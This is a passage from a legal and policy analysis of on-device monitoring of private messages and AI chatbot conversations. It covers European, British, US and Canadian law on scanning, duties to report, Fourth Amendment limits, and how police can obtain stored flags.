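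In Podchasov v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated a Telegram user's right to private life. Russian law required companies to store everyone's messages and help decrypt them, and it gave the security service access without adequate safeguards. The security service had sought to decrypt the messages of six Telegram users, and the court accepted that this would have required weakening encryption for all users. It found such a requirement disproportionate and noted that the police have other ways to investigate.

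The judgment doesn't settle whether a government could defend client-side scanning by arguing that it leaves the encryption alone, because the phone checks the message before encrypting it. The court condemned several features of Russian law together, so a narrower law that required a judge's approval might survive. But its central objection was to exposing everyone's messages in order to read those of a few suspects, and the same objection could be made to a compulsory scanner that reports people. Russia has left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, but British and EU courts still have to take the ruling into account.

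### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further towards compulsory scanning than anything in force in the EU. Under section 121, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a company to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, or to try to develop such technology. Ofcom must first get an expert's report, warn the company, and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. The section has no exception for encrypted services. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible, but the power stayed in the Act.

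This power does not cover most private conversations with an AI. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom as saying that chatbots that let people talk only to the chatbot are "not subject to regulation at all". An assistant that searches the web might count as a search service, but a section 121 order would then apply to its search results, not to what the user types.

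The government wants to close this gap. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ministers planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill so they could require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. A provider could comply with such a rule by changing what the assistant produces, without reporting anyone.

Ministers have also shown interest in checks on the device. In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the government said it wanted to work with technology companies to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view nude images. Only software on the phone could stop a child from taking such a picture, and it could do so without reporting the child to anyone. But the software would have to distinguish children from adults, so adults might have to prove their age to get an unfiltered camera. It would also put a scanner on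 nearly every phone, and a later government could ask for it to be used for other purposes, as the film studios did with BT's filter.

### The United States: a duty to report, but not to search

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 this duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. But the section includes an express provision that providers don't have to monitor users or search for such material.

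Federal law imposes no similar duty to report threats of violence or suicidal remarks. It does let providers give the police the contents of communications if the providers believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that this rule dates from the era of email and now governs referrals of much more intimate material. Companies decide for themselves what counts as an emergency.

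### When a company's scan becomes a government search

Requiring companies to scan could make the evidence unusable, which gives Congress a practical reason not to do it. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires a warrant based on probable cause, but it doesn't restrict private companies. If Google searches its customers' files for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, prosecutors can generally use it.

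The law treats monitoring differently if the company is acting for the government. Suppose Congress required every AI provider to install a local monitor that reported violent threats to the police. A defendant would argue that the monitor had searched his phone for the government without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If the court agreed, it could exclude the monitor's report and any evidence the police found because of it, such as a gun.

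Strong government encouragement might have the same effect as a command. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to give workers certain drug and alcohol tests. It treated even these optional tests as government action because the government had removed the legal barriers to them, made clear that it wanted them, and wanted to share the results. In cases involving company reports of child abuse material, prosecutors have so far mostly avoided this problem by showing that the companies have their own reasons to scan, such as keeping customers and advertisers.

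This argument doesn't apply to NCMEC. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email, and NCMEC then opened the email and three other attachments. A federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent, and held that opening the email and those attachments was a search. A phone that sent conversations straight to NCMEC would raise the same problem.

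The government could argue that courts allow some searches without suspicion if their main purpose is something other than ordinary crime-fighting. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because they were meant to prevent accidents, but a monitor that reports people to the police looks much more like crime-fighting. Courts also often admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a law that a court later struck down, so the government might still be able to use the monitor's evidence in the first prosecutions.

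To defend scanning for illegal images, the government could cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), which held that a drug dog's sniff of a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only whether the car contains something illegal to possess. Matching images against a list of illegal ones is similar, although the scanner would be inside the phone, while the dog stayed outside the car. Monitoring for threats doesn't fit the comparison, because the monitor has to interpret lawful conversations to find unlawful ones.

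These objections are much weaker against a law that only requires a warning. If the phone shows a helpline and sends nothing, the government learns nothing about the user and has no evidence to bring to court.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol that includes crisis referrals, and operators must publish it. Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law requires the operator to tell the police or a parent.

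Both laws focus on chatbots that sustain something like a relationship with the user, and it isn't always clear whether a general assistant qualifies. If it does, a local monitor could probably do the detection and show the referral, because neither law requires a human reviewer or a server.

California's reporting rule would be harder to meet. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, without including personal information about users. A provider that receives nothing from people's phones cannot count those referrals. Secure aggregation could supply a total with a typical error of about one or two referrals. SB 243 does not mention approximate counts, so the state would have to decide whether to accept one.

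### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

In Canada, the failure to report the Tumbler Ridge killer's account led to calls for a legal duty to report. Early in 2026, the AI minister was reportedly considering whether to press companies to report more of the risks they found in private chats (Geist, *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, 2026). The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked one (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

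The bill would instead require companies to disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police when a user poses a risk to others (JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026)). Outsiders could then see a change like the one OpenAI made to its rules after June 2025, though they would still need figures on how the company applied those rules.

Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the other duties the bill would place on chatbot operators. They would have to reduce the risk of the chatbot communicating harmful content or behaving harmfully, for example by encouraging suicide, posing as a doctor or manipulating users into withdrawing from other people. They would also need emergency measures for crises. Fines could reach 5% of the company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. Most of these duties concern the chatbot's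 conduct, and a local monitor that interrupted a dangerous reply could help a company meet them without identifying the user.

Critics expect companies to go further than the bill requires. An Epoch Times column, republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This is plausible, particularly while the details of the emergency measures are missing. Torys notes that the bill explicitly exempts social media companies from searching proactively for the content they must remove, but mentions no equivalent exemption for chatbots. The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in August, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* page.

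### What the provider does not know

Lawsuits may influence providers more than any of these statutes. People suing AI companies generally argue that the company knew, or should have known, that its product could cause harm. Christakis and Swire point out that this gives providers an incentive to monitor conversations less carefully, because monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a danger. For example, OpenAI had a system that flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account, so its critics can say that OpenAI staff read it.

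A provider that cannot read conversations has no such records. Christakis and Swire call the consequence "no knowledge, no liability", although they don't think it holds completely. Someone who was harmed could still argue that the provider should have known enough to prevent it. The court would then look at choices the provider made before the conversation, such as what it trained the model to refuse and how it set its classifiers.

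A local monitor complicates this because the provider's software has detected the danger but nobody at the company has heard about it. A flag that stays on the phone probably doesn't give the provider "actual knowledge" under the American reporting law, since courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees know, and no employee has access to the flag. A prosecutor might allege wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided confirming. But the Supreme Court requires that the defendant believed the particular fact was highly probable, and a general awareness that some users must be breaking the law would be unlikely to meet that standard.

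The provider's duty to report could change if the phone sends it a flag. A flag that ties a named account to a match with a known abuse image gives the provider a specific fact, and the provider might then have to report the user without having seen the picture. A flag from a classifier that is often wrong is weaker evidence, but a cautious company would probably report it too. A provider that wants to avoid this should not receive individual flags, even ones without text.

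Keeping flags on the phone would do less to protect the provider from a claim about the monitor's design. Suppose a man dies by suicide after his phone has flagged 14 conversations and shown the same helpline number each time. His family unlocks the phone and finds the flags. The provider knew nothing about him, but the family can argue that it designed software that could recognise the danger but responded too weakly. Their lawyers could also demand the provider's test results, which might show that it knew most users ignored the message. The provider could reasonably answer that a stronger response would have exposed many people flagged by mistake, but a jury might not accept that defence.

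A company could try to avoid the claim by having no monitor, but the family could then argue that a safer design was available. Not knowing about the danger will help a company even less under the new EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer physical or medically recognised psychological harm will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless or knew about the danger.

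### Can the police take the flags with the phone?

The police can usually read flags stored on a phone if they have lawful access to the phone's contents. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. A warrant must describe what the police may look for, but one that covers conversations about a suspected attack would probably cover the monitor's list of flags too. Police don't need a warrant in some emergencies, or if the owner agrees to the search, as the Missouri student did.

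Police who have a warrant to search a phone may still need its passcode. American courts disagree about when the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, allows police to force someone to reveal a passcode or unlock the phone with a fingerprint. In Britain, police can serve a notice requiring someone to provide a password or decrypt the data, and refusing is a crime. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that police need approval from a court or an independent body before they try to read a phone's data, except in urgent cases. The court didn't limit such searches to serious crimes.

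A flag could also help the police get a warrant to search something else, such as the owner's home. American courts accept an alert from a drug dog as probable cause if the dog has proved reliable in training or testing. By that standard, a judge should ask how often the monitor's flags are correct, but a judge who saw only "violent threat: high confidence" might not think to ask. If fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, as in the first example of monitoring for planned attacks, a flag alone should not justify a search.

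Flags can also end up in civil court. In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, the other side can demand relevant records, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* warns that these can include ordinary people's AI conversations. A parent seeking custody would obviously want a list showing that the other parent's phone had flagged 30 conversations for self-harm, even if all 30 were discussions of a novel.

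A list kept on the device might still reach companies. If the phone automatically backs it up to a cloud service without end-to-end encryption, the police can get it from that service with a warrant. The user may not learn of the search until later, as happened to the father whose Google account the San Francisco police examined.

No US federal law requires a local monitor to save its flags. Providers must preserve what they report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) for a year, but that duty begins only when they make a report. Deleting saved flags by hand is riskier than never saving them, because someone who deletes them after learning of an investigation may be committing a crime by destroying evidence.
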